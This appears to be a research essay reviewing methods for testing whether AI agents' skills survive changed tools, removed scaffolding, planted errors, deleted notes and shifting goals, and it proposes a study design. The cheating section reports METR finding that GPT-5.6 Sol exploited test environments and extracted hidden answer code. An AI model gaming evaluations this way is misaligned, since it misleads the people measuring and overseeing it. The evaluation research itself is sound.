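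Agents trained by reinforcement learning seem to depend less on names than agents trained by imitation, but they still depend on them. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained by imitation chose wrong tools more often than agents trained by reinforcement learning when names were misleading or missing, and both became less robust as training continued. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at calling tools by 9.6 points, while the gap between original and altered interfaces grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points. These figures imply that accuracy on altered interfaces also rose, by 6.7 points, so a model can really improve even as the gap widens.

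The new descriptions also need to be as clear as the old ones. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites studies in which rewriting descriptions made agents more reliable, and small edits to them strongly changed which tool the agents chose.

### Disturbing current commercial models

Most of the renaming experiments used small or older models. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in the Codex scaffold. It used 25 tasks in banking, consulting and law from the APEX-Agents benchmark and 25 tasks with ordinary software from the Toolathlon benchmark. Each task had 12 altered versions. Each version changed the request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions by removing something needed, adding something irrelevant or inserting something false.

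On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.5 on the unaltered versions and averaged 80.6 on the altered ones, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 81.0 to an average of 68.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered tasks, 88.0, but averaged only 47.0 on the altered ones.

Smaller differences in this study mean little, because the models attempted each version only once. On the software tasks, Opus 5 lost 3.7 points, which is less than one task in 25.

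For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the researchers also compared different edits to the tools. Replacing a description with a false one lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5.3. With 19 cases of each, the difference is about three tasks, but it has a plausible explanation. A missing tool soon causes an error, whereas a false description may cause none. If a description wrongly says that a tool cannot read a certain type of file, an agent may never try. That shows that the agent didn't check the description, not that it can't use the tool, and many users would want an agent to trust its documentation.

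### Lengthening the task

Even a model with a fully internalised skill will fail more often on 40-file jobs than on ten-file jobs, because each extra file is another chance to fail. If a model completes 90% of ten-file jobs and its accuracy per file stays constant, it should complete 0.9⁴, or 66%, of 40-file jobs. A result near 66% would mean that length adds no difficulty beyond those extra chances to fail, whereas a result of 20% would mean that something else goes wrong in long runs.

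The researcher has to make sure the later files are no harder than the earlier ones, most easily by giving every agent the files in random order. A full context window or a limit on output can also look like a loss of skill. Recording whether each file is right helps detect this, because it shows whether accuracy declines gradually or drops when the scaffold compacts the context.

Sinha and colleagues did this kind of experiment with running totals. To run it on work such as software migration, researchers would need many jobs built from interchangeable parts, and real projects rarely divide into such parts.

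### Planting an error

Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the model's own history. An agent with tools can look for evidence of such an error and repair the damage, rather than just ignore it. In the invoicing job, the researcher could wait until the agent has converted ten files, secretly remove the tax from one, and count the steps before the agent notices. Some runs should contain a harmless oddity instead, such as an unusual variable name, because otherwise an agent that rewrites everything would seem excellent at finding errors.

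Xu and colleagues read the traces of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task it had completed in its normal form. In 27 of the runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13 runs, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools.

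These failures seem to reflect a missing habit of checking, but the sample excludes runs in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered, because those would have counted as successes. The traces therefore do not show how often it caught an error. An agent may also check something without commenting on it.

### Deleting notes and interrupting a run

*The Agent Board* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent writes down what it will need. The agent moves database tables one at a time and discovers partway through that it must use a particular setting from then on. It then starts a job that takes hours, and must end its turn and leave a note. When told only that the note's reader would not have seen the conversation, the agent later resumed correctly in 20 of 20 runs with ten tables, 15 of 20 with 50 and one of 20 with 200.

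The agent left the setting out of its note more often as the history grew longer. Runs with empty or vague notes failed every time, which shows that the agent could not recover the setting from elsewhere. An internalised note-keeping skill should not deteriorate as the history grows. But the experiment covers only one type of job and one crucial fact.

Deleting an agent's notes is a weaker test of note-keeping when the same information exists elsewhere. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted earlier reasoning from agents doing office tasks. Deleting all of it lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.67, while keeping only the latest reasoning preserved the full score. Once the agent had saved its code to disk, deletion didn't change the score, although the agent then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning. Zhou and colleagues explain that coding agents can resume from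 drafts and other files in their workspace. Rebuilding a record from files is a useful skill, but it does not show that the agent takes good notes.

An agent can also do extra work that its success rate doesn't reflect. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deleted parts of the traces of two coding agents as they worked. Trae agent solved as many tasks with 75% of the tool output deleted as it did when the deletion was delayed. But it looped in 41 to 60 of its runs, and its typical run came close to the turn limit. Mini-SWE-agent hardly ever looped but solved 14 fewer tasks.

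### Changing the goal

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 tasks on websites. They sent the agent a message after it had done about 60% of the actions it had needed in an uninterrupted run. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail. The combined instructions always amounted to the original task, so the researchers could score the result automatically.

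After a requirement was added mid-task, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the final goal within ten more actions in about 50% of tasks, and within 30 in about 55%. It did best of the six models tested, although it had also helped to write the messages announcing the changes. After a correction, its success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions, while agents that never received the correction almost never met the corrected goal. Withdrawing details was a weaker test, because agents often reached the final goal without being told about the change.

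These comparisons show that the agents needed the messages and often used them, but not how much the interruption itself reduced their success rate. Measuring that would require runs in which the agent knew the final goal from the start. A success rate of only 57% in those runs would mean that Opus had coped with the change almost perfectly, while 80% would mean that it had coped badly.

The interruptions were also mild, because they did not invalidate work already done. A harder test would tell the invoicing agent at file 24 that every total must use a different rounding rule, so it would have to revisit the first 23. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) runs a related test without a long series of actions, by changing the problem while the model is still reasoning about it.

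### False positives

Familiar tasks can make a weak agent look skilled. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* deleted all tool output, and mini-SWE-agent still solved 14 tasks without seeing the contents of any file. It may have remembered the code from training, or the bug reports may have given the answers away. Either way, those 14 successes are poor evidence that it can investigate a fault. Running an agent without the information it should need is therefore a useful check for contaminated tasks. Writing new tasks after the models' training cutoff is even safer.

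Test scores can miss how an agent reached its result. *Orchard* points out that hidden tests give the same score to an agent that reproduces a bug and checks its fix and to one that ignores a failing check and submits anyway. During training, a second model scored the agent's process, including whether it wrote relevant tests and took failures seriously. This can distinguish a habit from a lucky result, but the second model may make mistakes too.

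Cheating can distort a measurement even more. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

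| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose an agent solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researcher leaves out the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If agents cheat mainly on tasks they cannot solve, leaving those runs out removes failures and makes the agent look better. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

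METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who would reject a cheated result, but it may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again. METR also suspects that how often a model cheats depends on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks, as well as on the model itself.

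OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.

### False negatives

A capable model can fail because its prompt is misleading about what the researcher wants. For example, a model instructed to work without supervision may guess a missing figure instead of asking for it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a simulated user supplied missing information only when the agent asked, so that instruction would have made the agent look careless. To address this problem, researchers can give each model the same number of attempts at improving its prompt, on tasks they do not use in the test. Using the same prompt for every model would not be enough, because it may suit one better than another.

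A budget based on normal runs can also be too small for runs disturbed by an alteration. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after an alteration, but the median hardly changed because the increase came from a few runs that used far more. With a tight limit, some of those runs would have failed. Zou and colleagues avoid relying on a single limit by reporting how many tasks an agent has solved after each number of further actions. If that total stops rising before the limit, a larger budget would probably not help.

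An agent can also fail a test because of demands unrelated to the skill, such as the exact punctuation of a tool call. To check for this, the researcher can first give the agent a short exercise with each new tool. If it cannot complete the exercise, its later failures are weak evidence of poor planning or coherence. If it can use every tool but stops checking its work in a long job, the format is probably not the cause.

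### A study of two model generations

One study could both remove the scaffold and change the tools. It would test an older and a newer model from the same developer, each in a plain loop and in a rich scaffold that adds a planner, a to-do list with reminders and a reviewer to that loop, like those in the developer's own product. In each setup, the models would be tested once with the product's tools and once with tools that do the same things but have different names, input formats and result layouts. Two models, two setups and two tool sets give eight conditions.

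The test would use 200 new tasks, half in software and half in office work, each taking a skilled person between 30 minutes and four hours. A pilot on other tasks would help the researchers choose a difficulty at which both models mostly score between 20% and 80%, so that scores have room to rise or fall. Running each task four times in each condition would make 6,400 runs and cost about $19,000, assuming $3 a run.

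Let *L* be the log-odds of a model's average success rate. For each model, the researchers would compute

scaffold gap = *L*(rich) − *L*(plain), separately for each tool set

tool loss = *L*(familiar tools) − *L*(new tools), in the plain loop

and then compare the two generations. They would also compare the scaffold gaps for familiar and new tools, because a model might plan and check its work unaided only with tools it knows. The success rates in this table are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts.

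| | Plain loop, familiar tools | Rich scaffold, familiar tools | Plain loop, new tools | Rich scaffold, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 55% | 20% | 42% |
| Newer model with a portable skill | 70% | 75% | 67% | 72% |
| Newer model with a skill tied to familiar tools | 70% | 75% | 40% | 62% |
| Newer model that is more able but equally reliant on the scaffold | 55% | 78% | 44% | 70% |

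If the newer model has a portable skill, its scaffold gap shrinks from 1.05 to 0.25 with familiar tools and stays small with new ones. If the skill is tied to familiar tools, the gap also shrinks to 0.25 with those tools but is 0.90 with new ones, so distinguishing the two cases requires testing with new tools. If the model has improved in other ways but relies on the scaffold as much as its predecessor did, the gap is about 1.1 with both tool sets.

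The sample should be large enough to detect such differences. Suppose the chance variation within a task, *p*(1 − *p*), averages 0.12, and the true effect of changing scaffolds or tools varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then

√[(2 × 0.12/4 + 0.2²)/200] ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. Comparing that difference between two models raises the error to about 3.2 points, so the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point change in the scaffold gap. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the error by 29%, while doubling the runs per task would reduce it by only 16%.

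To guard against false results, the researchers would give each agent a short exercise with the tools, allow several times as many tokens as a typical successful pilot run used, and read a random sample of passes and failures. They would report results under each of METR's three ways of treating cheating, and rerun the affected tasks after closing the loopholes.

Another 1,600 runs would cover the remaining disturbances. On 50 of the tasks, in the plain loop with the new tools, the researchers would plant an error, delete the agent's notes or change the goal. Testing each disturbance four times per task with each of two models would take 1,200 runs. In the other 400, agents would have the changed goal from the start, for comparison with those that learned of it midway.

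A difference between the plain loop and the rich scaffold could still come from how the rich one is arranged. Adding a third scaffold that offers the same kinds of help in an unfamiliar form would test this, but it would require four more conditions. The researchers would also have to rely on the developer's statements or public documentation to determine which tools each model knew.

### What researchers have tested on frontier models

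Removing parts of the scaffold and switching scaffolds are the most common of these tests on leading commercial models. Developers and outside researchers have both run such tests, but they have rarely tested every combination of removed parts, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a scaffold is unfamiliar to a model.

There is much less evidence on changed tools. Xu and colleagues included altered tool descriptions in their tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but they break down results by type of alteration only for five other models. The newest commercial model in Gu and colleagues' renaming experiment was GPT-5 mini. We therefore know that the two leading models lose some accuracy when something in their surroundings changes, but not how much they depend on the names and formats of their tools.

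Sinha and colleagues used artificial sums to test models on tasks of different lengths, including 2025 frontier models such as GPT-5, but they planted errors mainly in the histories of open models. Xu and colleagues gave newer commercial models false information, which tests whether a model questions its sources but not whether it corrects its own mistakes. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, one of which withheld the model's earlier reasoning, and this comes close to a test of deleted records. Zou and colleagues changed the goal for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have overtaken.

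None of these studies tested two generations of a frontier model with two scaffolds and two tool sets, so their separate results cannot show whether a newer model that needs less scaffolding with familiar tools would also need less with tools it has never used.
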